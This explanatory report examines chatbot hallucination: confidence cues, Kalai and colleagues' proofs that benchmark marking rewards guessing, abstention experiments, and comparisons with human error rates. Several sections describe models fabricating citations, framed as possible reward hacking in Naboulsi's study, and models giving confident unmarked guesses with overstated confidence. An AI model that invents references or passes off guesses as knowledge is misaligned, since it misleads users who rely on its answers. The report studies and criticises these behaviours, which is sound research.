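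People relied on plain replies, such as "The answer is", even more than on strongly worded ones. Strong wording can imply doubt. A friend who says "The shop is shut" sounds as if she has seen it, while "I'm absolutely certain the shop is shut" suggests that somebody has questioned it. Chatbots rarely mention their confidence unless someone asks, so most of their false answers are worded plainly, the style people trust most.

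People also judge confidence by cues other than words. In a study led by Clara Colombatto of the University of Waterloo, people judged the confidence of humans and AI systems. They often took fast or easy-looking answers as signs of confidence, according to Digital Citizen's *People may trust AI too much because it sounds confident*. A person who answers at once usually does know the answer, but this cue fails with chatbots, which can invent a meaning for PGGB as quickly and smoothly as they give the capital of France. Euro Security's *When machines seem more credible than humans* (2026) adds that people rated an AI system's answers as more credible than a human's, even when the content was the same.

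### Whether a probability is a weaker commitment

Suppose a chatbot outputs "There is a 70% chance that the Treaty of Tordesillas dates from 1494." This could be a full assertion about a probability or a partial assertion about the treaty. Either way, it seems to commit a speaker to less than the same sentence without the probability. "It is raining, but I don't know whether it is" sounds wrong, much as Moore's sentence about belief does, while "It is probably raining, but I don't know whether it is" sounds fine. Someone who says "probably" doesn't claim to know that it is raining, though we can still criticise her if her evidence pointed the other way.

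A single statement of confidence is harder to prove wrong. The treaty does date from 1494, but a speaker who gave that date a 30% chance hasn't been refuted in the way that someone who said "1529" has. Her record over many statements can still count against her. If it rains on only three in ten of the days for which a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain, that is evidence that her 70% forecasts are overconfident, even though no single forecast was false. Each forecast commits her to little, but together they commit her to quite a lot, and the Brier score is one way to check them against what happened.

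This doesn't help anyone who wants to show that chatbots assert things, because Butlin and Viebahn's requirements concern the speaker, not the strength of the claim. If a chatbot faces no consequences for being wrong, it faces none for being badly calibrated either. Proto-assertion also differs from hedging. The toddler who says "Zoo!" has no doubt about where she went but may be only partway to asserting it, whereas the forecaster fully commits herself to a cautious claim. A chatbot's "70%" could be both hedged and less than a full assertion.

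A stated probability doesn't have to express a degree of belief to be useful. ffrench-Constant and colleagues warn that these probabilities may partly reflect how a model follows instructions or how someone phrased the prompt, and the experiments with roles and with answers credited to the user support this. A user can still rely on a stated confidence of 70% if about 70% of the answers given with that confidence to questions like hers are right.

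A user who relies on a chatbot's stated confidence needs someone to be accountable for how well that confidence has matched its accuracy. A manufacturer that prints "accurate to within 0.5°C" on a thermometer makes a promise about all of the thermometer's readings, and customers can complain if the readings are less accurate than that. A developer that published how often its chatbot's "70%" answers were right in each subject would be making the same kind of promise, and users could hold the developer to it whether or not the chatbot's answers count as assertions.

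## Why training and testing lead models to guess

A chatbot could avoid many unmarked guesses by declining to answer when it is unlikely to be right. In their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues describe two pressures against this. Learning to predict text makes a base model produce some falsehoods even if all its training text is true, and the tests developers use to compare finished models give no credit for "I don't know". They prove the claim about base models mathematically. Their claim about tests depends partly on arithmetic and partly on how developers behave, which is harder to establish.

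### Recognising valid text and producing it

Kalai and colleagues compare producing valid text with judging whether a text is valid. Any language model can do the judging, because it gives every text a probability. We can count the model as labelling a text valid if that probability is above a set cutoff. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model's error rate when producing text is at least roughly twice its error rate when judging.

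To state this exactly, take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. "I don't know" counts as valid. Then:

- p(x) is the probability of text x in the source of the training text, which contains no errors.
- q(x) is the probability that the model gives to x.
- err is the total probability that the model gives to errors, which is how often it produces one.
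- |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in the two sets.
- err_iiv is the model's rate of mistakes on an "is it valid" test. Half the items are valid texts drawn according to p, and half are errors picked at random. The model labels x valid if q(x) is greater than 1/|E|.
- T is the set of texts that the model labels valid, and δ is the gap between the total probabilities that q and p give to T, or |q(T) − p(T)|.

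Theorem 1 holds for any model and any error-free source:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof deals separately with the two kinds of mistake a model can make on the test. When the model labels an error valid, it adds 1/(2|E|) to err_iiv, because each error makes up that share of the test. But the model must have given that error a probability above 1/|E|, all of which counts toward err, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

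Now suppose the model labels valid texts as errors. These are the valid texts outside T, and their share of the test is half their share of the training source. The total probability the model gives to all texts outside T must be within δ of the source's total. The model gives each of these texts at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones get at most |V|/|E| in total, and the rest must go to errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

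For example, suppose a model has to state a man's birthday, which it never saw in training, and it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and the other 364 are errors. No date's probability is above 1/364, so the model labels them all as errors. This is wrong for the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. T is empty, so δ is 0. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, about 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

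A model that always outputs "I don't know" never makes an error. This is consistent with the theorem because such a model has a large δ, since it gives all its probability to a reply that is much rarer in the training text. Base models should have a small δ. If a model gave the texts in T too much or too little total probability, scaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, and training tends to make improvements that simple.

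A small δ is a weak form of calibration, but it concerns the probabilities of whole texts, not statements such as "I'm 80% sure". Kalai and colleagues say that a chatbot should be poorly calibrated in this sense, because it should decline more often than its training text does. So the theorem doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable. In the 2025 version of the argument, OpenAI points out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a calculator and a database and otherwise output "I don't know".

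### Birthdays, capitals and references

Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from his name. For facts like this, which follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate from the singleton rate:

sr = (number of facts that appear exactly once) / N

where N is the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, they expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

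The errors come mainly from birthdays the model has never seen, since it could memorise one it has seen even once. The singletons are used to estimate how common these unseen birthdays are, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds, and 200 of them are the only one of their species on her list, there is about a 20% chance that the next bird will belong to a species she hasn't recorded. Similarly, if many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others are probably missing from it.

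The full result, Theorem 3, holds with at least 99% probability:

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The extra terms matter unless N is very large. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% for 100 million examples, but about 8% for a million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate of about the singleton rate or less, so the bound can't be much higher.

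The theorem assumes that each correct answer is random and can be written in only one way, and that users ask about facts in the same proportions as they appear in the training text. Kalai and colleagues call the last assumption unrealistic, though they think errors may be even more common when it doesn't hold. They say that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the relationship.

Capital cities appear many times in the training text, so their singleton rate is close to zero. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee any errors about them, and models rarely get them wrong. But models often make up references to books and articles, even though published works also tend to appear in several places, such as their authors' web pages, CVs and other papers' bibliographies. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database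 does, not because of a gap in the data.

They give an example of an error caused by a poor model. An old-fashioned trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, so it can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of". If the two are equally common, it will choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

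### Marking that rewards guessing

Post-training can teach a model to decline to answer, but most tests give no credit for declining. Under right-or-wrong marking, an answer with probability c of being right has an expected score of c, while declining scores 0. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than declining, even a guess at a birthday with a 1 in 365 chance. Kalai and colleagues prove that declining is never the best choice under this marking, whatever the test-taker believes, because if one of a finite number of possible answers is right, at least one of them must have a probability above zero.

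"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA (hard science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a model grades chatbot replies from 1 to 10. A reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so a chatbot may still score higher by making something up than by saying it doesn't know.

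A benchmark can encourage guessing even if nobody trains a model on it, because developers use the scores to choose data, designs and training methods. If a new method makes a model decline to answer when it is unsure, the model's accuracy may fall and the developer may drop the method. This is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues show only that the incentive exists, not how many hallucinations it causes. Developers can also resist the incentive, as Google did when it released Gemini 4 Argon despite the model's lower accuracy on AA-Omniscience. But that benchmark's index penalises wrong answers, so we would also expect such a release if developers respond to how benchmarks are scored.

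In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tried to separate what models can do from what training rewards. Naboulsi tested 12 versions of open-weight models, from before, during and after post-training, on 900 questions about American court cases, scientific papers and medicine. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations increased fabrication sharply in the post-trained models but not in the original base models.

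This makes poor memory alone a less likely explanation for fake references, since the base models had presumably learned about as much, but it doesn't show that rewards are the cause. Before running the experiment, Naboulsi predicted that fabrication would rise most on the questions where it was most tempting, and it didn't. The post-trained models may have been following the instruction to provide citations. To settle the question, Naboulsi says, someone would have to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication changes too.

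### Stating the penalty

The standard remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −L. An answer with probability c of being right then has an expected score of c − (1 − c)L, which is above zero only if

c > L/(1 + L)

This threshold, t, is 75% if a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it is worth giving. At 70% the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so declining is better. Penalties of 0, 1 and 9 points give thresholds of 0%, 50% and 90%.

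A tester can create the same incentive by giving one point for a right answer, t points for declining and none for a wrong answer. With t = 0.75, a student who declines is sure to get 0.75 points, so she should answer only if her chance of being right is above 75%.

Penalties like this are common in human exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Students are told about them in advance, but the questions given to language models usually don't mention them. Kalai and colleagues propose writing the scoring rule into the question, which they call an open rubric. Without one, a model has no information about how serious a mistake would be, and this varies a great deal: an invented weight limit for a lift does more harm than an invented acronym. An open rubric also removes the conflict between accuracy and caution, because the same model can guess when the rules favour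 guessing and decline when they don't.

To test the idea, Kalai and colleagues gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four of the best models available in February 2026. They also tried a simple way of reducing hallucinations. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer, and otherwise the model declines. When the rubric has no penalty for wrong answers, the model picks the better of its two answers instead. The table shows average scores without and with this check.

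| Model | Rule not stated, L = 0 | Rule not stated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

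A score with L = 0 is accuracy, and a score with L = 1 is accuracy minus the error rate. So GPT-5 got 49% of the questions right and 44% wrong without the check, and 42% right and 14% wrong with it. For every 100 questions, most users would gladly give up 7 right answers to avoid 30 wrong ones, but the check would lower GPT-5's score on an accuracy leaderboard by 7 points.

With the rule stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. The comparison at L = 0 is a little generous, because the check there is a different procedure that chooses between two answers and never declines. The check also helped at L = 1 when nobody had told the models about the penalty, so the penalty alone is enough for caution to improve scores. Stating the rule mainly lets a cautious system avoid losing points when a tester measures accuracy.

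Stating the rule also changed the models' behaviour without the check. GPT-5's score at L = 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and the other three models' scores rose too. Kalai and colleagues report that the models declined more often as the threshold went up, in all cases but one. But they still declined far too rarely. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at L = 3 means that fewer than three quarters of the answers a model gave were right.

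Kalai and colleagues admit that people rarely state a penalty for mistakes when they ask a chatbot a question. A model that does well when the penalty is stated might still misjudge how much a mistake matters to a particular user. Their scoring also doesn't account for hedged answers such as "I would guess 1494", which are often the most helpful replies.

### Tests by other researchers

Other researchers have found that models respond to stated penalties much less than this, or not at all. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models that they would lose points for a wrong answer, and varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 points. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. The models still answered almost everything, including questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which they mostly got wrong. Explicitly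 telling them to use their own confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves by discarding every answer whose stated confidence was below it. With penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's score on Humanity's Last Exam from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. The model's stated confidence was therefore useful, but the model had not used it to decide when to answer. The score was still below the zero that declining every question would earn, because the stated confidence was too high.

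Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested Kalai and colleagues' wording on smaller open models. At a confidence threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate of 12 model versions from 20% to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models declined slightly less often at the higher threshold. On an average of 13.5% of the questions, a model declined at one threshold but answered at a stricter one, which is inconsistent if its confidence stayed the same.

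Training one of these models to follow the rule only partly worked. After training at thresholds of 50% and 90%, it answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. At 75% it answered 1% of questions, but over 90% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words". A later version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but adding the same line also made it answer questions it had been declining.

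Moon's models had between 3 and 32 billion parameters and were much weaker than the four in the *Nature* paper, so the results don't contradict each other. Frontier models may respond to thresholds that don't affect small models. It is harder to explain why Wang and colleagues' models, some of which were fairly strong, hardly responded. Wording may be part of the reason, because Kalai and colleagues' prompt states the threshold and offers a reward for declining. According to Moon, *I-CALM* (2026) found that models respond far more to a reward for declining than to a penalty for errors, even though the two can create the same incentive. But Kalai and colleagues got similar results when they tried penalties in a small test.

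### Guessing and indifference to truth

Hicks and colleagues, who call chatbot output bullshit, could cite Theorem 1 in support. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the text people write, and where the facts follow no pattern, a wrong date fits as well as the right one. But the theorem also implies that a well-fitted base model that rarely produces errors must be good at telling valid texts from errors, so truth affects its output. This result is modest because the test of this ability uses random errors, and a model could classify those correctly while still classifying a popular myth as valid.

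The argument about exams supports a different criticism of chatbots from the charge that they bullshit. A student who guesses to raise her mark still has to work out which answer is most likely to be true. Right-or-wrong marking gives her a reason to do that, but no reason to care whether she knows the answer or to let the examiner see that she is guessing. If chatbots have learned to behave like her, they are indifferent to whether a true answer comes from knowledge or luck, but not to whether the answer is true. By Williamson's rule that speakers should assert only what they know, a lucky guess at the date of a treaty is improper even though it is true.

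The two kinds of indifference look the same with PGGB, because choosing a guess carefully makes little difference when even the best guess is almost certainly wrong. To tell them apart, we need to know what a model does when it can decline to answer or when mistakes are penalized. The four frontier models declined more often as the stakes rose, which critics of the bullshit view can cite as evidence. This evidence is weaker than it seems, since Moon showed that just mentioning abstention in a prompt can make a model decline far more often.

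In Kalai and colleagues' test on SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. It left 63.2% of the questions unanswered, which is why it made far fewer errors than o4-mini. When the researchers told it that guessing carried no penalty, it answered nearly all of them. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, while its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. If its other answers stayed about the same, only about 9% of the new guesses were right, compared with 43% of the answers it had given before.

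Moon's small models did something similar even though they didn't adjust to the threshold. When given the line about abstaining, they answered fewer than one question in ten and got more than 80% of those right. When they had to answer everything, they were right 35% to 61% of the time. So a model that doesn't adjust to the stakes can still be sensitive to which of its answers are likely to be true.

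Researchers also have some evidence of how this works inside a model. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an experiment that altered the internal activity associated with confidence in Gemma 3 27B. The model declined to answer 66.5% of the time when researchers lowered its confidence as far as they could, and 7.0% of the time when they raised it. Its decision to answer therefore depended on an internal state, but that state may not be a good guide to the truth. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes a pattern of activity that strongly predicts whether a model will decline, and finds it almost unrelated to the pattern that represents whether the answer is correct. If other models work like this, a chatbot could decline because its confidence is low and still give a false answer when its confidence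 is misplaced.

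## How model error rates compare with human ones

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told TechCrunch he suspected that AI models "probably hallucinate less than humans", though in "more surprising ways" (report republished by BusinessGhana). He also said that the comparison depends on how you measure it. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) reports that he cited tests in which Claude models beat people on factual quizzes, but it doesn't identify the tests.

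Amodei made separate claims about how often models and people make mistakes and what those mistakes are like. The claim about frequency is hard to test with a quiz. According to Business Today, he defined hallucination as "confidently saying something that's wrong", and a quiz that records only whether answers are right or wrong can't distinguish a confident mistake from a guess that the quiz's rules encouraged.

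### What a fair comparison needs

TechCrunch pointed out that most hallucination tests compare models only with one another. Testers who include people often leave out details that readers need. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on tests that ask models about images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, meaning a result for people on the same test, and only one of those stated a time limit.

A fair comparison of factual errors would have to settle at least these points:

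- Questions: people and models answer the same ones, and nobody has picked them because one side tends to get them wrong.
- Declining: both sides know whether they may say "I don't know" and what a wrong answer costs.
- Tools: both can search the web, or neither can.
- Time: the testers set a limit for the people and report it.
- People: the testers say how many took part, how they recruited them and what those people knew about the subject.

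*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends comparing models with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. That sample suits a claim about humans in general, but a patient choosing between a chatbot and a doctor needs to know how often doctors are wrong. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, does not specify which people to use, but asks developers to report how many there were, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited.

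People can also do badly on a test for reasons other than ignorance. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) recounts Chaz Firestone's distinction between performance and competence, under which a poor score may reflect how the test was given rather than what the test-taker can do. A volunteer who is tired by question 180 may also tick the wrong box. This matters a lot for judging who knows more, but less for measuring error rates, because a false answer counts as an error even if the person was tired.

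### People and models on the same questions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that invite answers based on popular misconceptions. The human baseline was one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each. The best model tested was a version of GPT-3 prompted to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain.

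Lin and colleagues counted such replies as truthful and separately recorded whether each answer was informative. The last row of this table is calculated from their results using Artificial Analysis' definition of the hallucination rate, with only answers that were both true and informative counted as correct.

| | Human participant | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| True and informative | 87% | 21% |
| True but uninformative | 7% | 37% |
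| False | 6% | 42% |
| Hallucination rate | ~46% | ~53% |

GPT-3 gave seven times as many false answers as the human participant, yet their hallucination rates, meaning the share of failures that were false statements, are close. The participant failed to give a good answer to only 13% of the questions, but nearly half of those failures were false statements. How much less the human "hallucinated" therefore depends on which rate we use.

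The comparison put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. It had no internet access, and Lin and colleagues had chosen 437 of the questions by testing a larger set on GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently got right. They also suspected that about a third of the participant's "false" answers were disagreements with the answer key. In any case, GPT-3 is far too old for its results to show how the models Amodei had in mind would perform. Giving the same questions to a current model would not fully solve the problem, because the questions and answers have been public since 2021 and the model may have learned them in training.

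The other well-known human baseline comes from GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had a PhD in the relevant field or were studying for one got 65% right, or 74% after an adjustment for flaws they later identified. Skilled non-experts got 34%, although they could search the web and spent an average of more than half an hour per question. Guessing would have earned 25%.

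Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists these human scores beside a score of 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, but the human and model scores come from different sets of questions. GPT-6 Astra answered GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of the test. The test's makers included a question in this subset only if both of the experts who checked it answered correctly and most of the non-experts didn't. This selection guaranteed that those experts scored 100% on the subset and those non-experts less than 50%.

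A fair human score for Diamond needs people who played no part in choosing the questions. OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer them and reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* that its o1 model had beaten these experts. OpenAI later gave the expert baseline as 70%, compared with 39% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 92% for GPT-5.2 in 2025. If the 70% comes from the same recruits, they missed 30% of the questions that two earlier experts had both answered correctly. Some of the earlier experts' correct answers were presumably lucky.

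The gap between 70% and 96% is too large for the choice of questions to explain, so the best models now clearly beat individual experts on this kind of test. On Vals AI's now-archived *GPQA Diamond* (2026) page, the top three models are within a point of one another. But a GPQA score is the share of questions answered correctly, so a chemist who would normally say "I'd have to look that up" will score better by guessing. Her wrong answers show that she didn't know, but we can't assume she would have given them to a colleague.

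ConfidenceBench comes closer to testing Amodei's claim, because it recorded how sure the test-takers were, but its human baseline is also a single volunteer.

### Someone who knows two answers in a hundred

Artificial Analysis shows no human score for AA-Omniscience, the test behind many of the published hallucination rates. To illustrate what one might look like, a hypothetical history teacher tries 100 of its questions on law, medicine and software without looking anything up. She answers two correctly, gets one wrong and says "I don't know" to the other 97. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 are published or estimated from published figures.

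| | Teacher (invented) | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2% | 79% |
| Error rate | 1% | ~12% |
| Hallucination rate | 1/98, or ~1% | ~57% |
| Wrong, out of questions attempted | 33% | ~13% |
| Index | 1 | 67 |

The teacher has a lower hallucination rate than any model on the list, the best of which has a rate of 4%, but people wouldn't ask her about contract law.

Now suppose the tester tells her to give a best guess every time, and all 97 guesses are wrong. Her hallucination rate rises to 100% and her index falls to −96, though she knows as much as before. If people hallucinate less than models on this test, the main reason may be that they are more willing to admit ignorance.

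The case also shows how both sides of the argument about Amodei's remark could be right. The model has a far worse hallucination rate than the teacher, but on the questions each one tried to answer, the teacher is wrong more than twice as often as the model. Real people would probably guess more than she does, particularly in conversation, where repeatedly saying "I don't know" is embarrassing. To find out how much more, testers would have to give the questions to a reasonable number of people and let them decline to answer.

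### Errors in published human work

Researchers have measured errors in published human work for much longer than errors in model outputs. For a study published in 2005, Scott Maier sent 4,800 stories from 14 American newspapers to people who had been sources for them and asked them to mark any mistakes. He got 3,287 replies. The sources found at least one factual error in 48% of the stories (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012, *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*). Including subjective errors, such as overemphasizing one aspect of a story, raises the figure to 61%, with an average of 1.36 errors per story, according to a blog post by Jonathan Stray.

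These figures are less damning than they look. A misspelled name counts as a factual error, and so does a misquotation, which sources reported in 21% of the stories. A source who regrets what she told a reporter has a reason to say he misquoted her, and earlier research found that reporters often disagreed with sources about what was a mistake. But oversensitive sources don't seem to account for all the reported errors. Porlezza and colleagues mention an Irish project in which researchers checked 54 newspaper items themselves and found errors in 29.

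Jim Giles reported the classic comparison of errors in encyclopedias in *Nature* in 2005. Experts reviewed articles on 42 scientific subjects from Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica* without knowing which was which. They found 162 problems in Wikipedia, about four per article, and 123 in *Britannica*, about three per article. Each encyclopedia had four serious errors. Britannica rejected the findings. The count included omissions and misleading statements as well as falsehoods, so it is closer to Saturn's test of financial advice than to a count of false claims.

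Scientists also misreport one another's work. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that checked about 32,000 quotations in medical writing. A "quotation" here is any claim that an author attributes to a source, whether or not it repeats the source's words. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong in some way and that 8.0% seriously misrepresent the source. In one serious case, an author wrote that immediate memory is intact in people with Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. In a minor case, an author wrote "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

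The same two researchers had published a much higher total, 25.4%, ten years earlier in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015). Human error rates evidently depend on the denominator as much as those of models do. Many of the underlying studies had divided the number of errors by the number of references, although authors cite each reference 1.56 times on average. When Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of quotations instead, the rate for the original 28 studies fell to 17.0%, and they found no improvement in accuracy over nearly four decades. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* had made a similar correction and arrived at 14.5%.

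### Why the two sets of figures don't line up

The 48% figure for newspaper stories isn't directly comparable to the 5.8% of GPT-5.2's responses that contained a major error, because the newspaper figure includes small errors and a news story usually makes more claims than a chatbot's reply. If the average story contains 40 checkable claims, 1.36 errors per story is an error rate of 3.4% per claim. With 100 claims, it would be 1.4%. Maier counted stories and errors, not claims, so we can't tell from his results which rate is closer.

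The opposite mistake is to compare newspapers' error rates with a model's score on AA-Omniscience. Testers choose its questions because they are hard, and don't let the model look anything up. Reporters choose what to write about, call people who know more than they do, usually have an editor, and leave out what they can't confirm. When a model declines a question, the tester records an abstention, but nobody records the sentences a careful reporter decided not to write. Published work is therefore more like the output of a chatbot that can search, choose what to write about, and have a second model check its drafts.

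The method of judging errors also differs. Maier relied on each story's own sources, while most model benchmarks rely on an answer key and another model.

The quotation studies are the easiest to turn into a fair comparison, because researchers could ask scientists and models to summarise the same papers and have the same people check both sets of summaries. This would measure faithfulness to a source, as Hagar and colleagues did with the TikTok documents. The existing figures don't show whether scientists or models would do better, because Hagar and colleagues found hallucinations in 30% of whole responses, whereas the 16.9% is a share of individual quotations.

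### Slips, borrowed mistakes and inventions

Amodei's other claim, that models err in more surprising ways, has some support. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, sorted 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei had published between 2020 and 2023. These were some of the main kinds:

| Kind of error | Example | Corrections |
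|---|---|---|
| Wrong name of a person, place or organisation | Washington State for Oregon State | 57 |
| Wrong number with the same number of digits | 30 million yen for 35 million | 29 |
| Wrong date | June 2020 for June 2021 | 24 |
| Wrong character with the same sound | Two ways of writing the surname Honda | 23 |
| Wrong number of digits | 2 tons for 20,000 tons | 15 |
| Wrong unit or period | Per barrel for per gallon | 11 |

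Iwamoto and colleagues then looked for the same kinds of error in two collections totaling 620 hallucinations. They found only one example of the last three kinds in the table, which make up 21% of the newspaper's corrections. Many of these errors seem to happen when a writer knows the right information but writes it down wrong. Unlike a model, a Japanese writer types the sound of a name and picks from the characters the software offers, so she can choose the wrong characters for Honda even when she knows how he writes his name.

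The hallucinations more often replaced one thing with another of the same type, such as Shinzo Abe with another former prime minister. These errors are less unusual than Amodei's remark suggests, since wrong names are also the largest group of newspaper corrections. The evidence is limited because the hallucinations were answers to quiz questions, which give a model fewer chances to confuse units such as barrels and gallons than a business story does. Also, 375 of them came from a collection whose makers deliberately induced the errors.

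Some model errors repeat common human misconceptions. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, while a smaller version said only that the mirror will shatter. GPT-3 also said that fortune cookies come from China, though it correctly said that chocolate chip cookies come from the United States. Lin and colleagues call these errors imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that are likely given the training text. In the model families they tested, larger models were generally less truthful, perhaps because they had learned the misconceptions better. Developers' later methods largely reversed that trend.

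The errors that do surprise people are inventions, like the nonexistent cases in court filings. The author who wrote "42 patients", by contrast, misreported a real paper. When a person gives the name, court and date of a case that never took place, we normally conclude that they are lying, because honest people don't come up with such details by accident. Detail is therefore good evidence that a person has looked something up, but much weaker evidence that a chatbot has, because a chatbot can produce a complete reference as easily as a vague one.

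Models can also get questions wrong that seem easy for them. The same week as Amodei's remark, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, complained that the models at the time got too many obvious questions wrong. If a doctor knows the dose of a rare drug, we can safely assume she knows the dose of a common one. Users who make the same assumption about a chatbot may trust it where they shouldn't, even if it makes fewer mistakes than the doctor overall.

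### How errors are noticed and repeated

Newspapers correct few of their errors. In Nieman Reports, Maier describes following up 1,220 stories that sources had identified as containing factual errors and finding corrections for 23 of them. Only about one source in ten had told the newspaper about a mistake. Of those who didn't, some thought the error was too small or that a correction would achieve nothing, and others feared reprisals. The newspapers received 130 complaints and printed four corrections in response. The Nikkei corrections may therefore be a poor sample of that newspaper's errors, because they include only those that somebody noticed and the editors thought worth fixing.

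Models might help to catch human errors before publication, but GPT-5.4 wasn't good at it. Iwamoto and colleagues planted errors in newspaper articles and asked it to mark the wrong words without consulting any sources. About 79% of the words it marked really were wrong, but it found only 39% of the wrong words, which gives an F-score of 52%. On 147 errors that Nikkei had published, its F-score was 17%. Those errors had already got past the newspaper's checks, so they were probably harder to spot, and many can't be found without outside information. A newer model with web access might do much better.

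Errors also spread when people copy from one another. Porlezza and colleagues describe research by Barbara Baerns, who found that about 90% of press agency news was correct, but that newspapers repeated the errors in the rest instead of correcting them. In medicine, Baethge and Jergas estimate that 5.3% of quotations cite a paper that only quotes the original, which makes an early misreading more likely to persist.

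A widely used chatbot can give many people the same wrong answer even if they don't copy from one another. Suppose 10,000 pupils each ask their own teacher when Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, and each teacher has a 10% chance of being wrong. About 1,000 pupils will get wrong dates, which will vary, and the rest will get the right one. If all 10,000 ask the same chatbot and it always answers 1529, they will all get the same wrong date.

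The chatbot and the teachers could still have the same error rate. Over many questions, a chatbot that is always wrong about one question in ten and always right about the rest misleads as many pupils as teachers who are each wrong a tenth of the time. The chatbot's mistake is harder to discover, though. Pupils who asked their teachers will find that their answers differ when they compare notes, while those who asked the chatbot will all have 1529. Asking the chatbot again won't help them unless its answers vary. Once someone notices the mistake, however, the developer may be able to correct the date for every future user, whereas a thousand mistaken teachers would each have to learn it separately.
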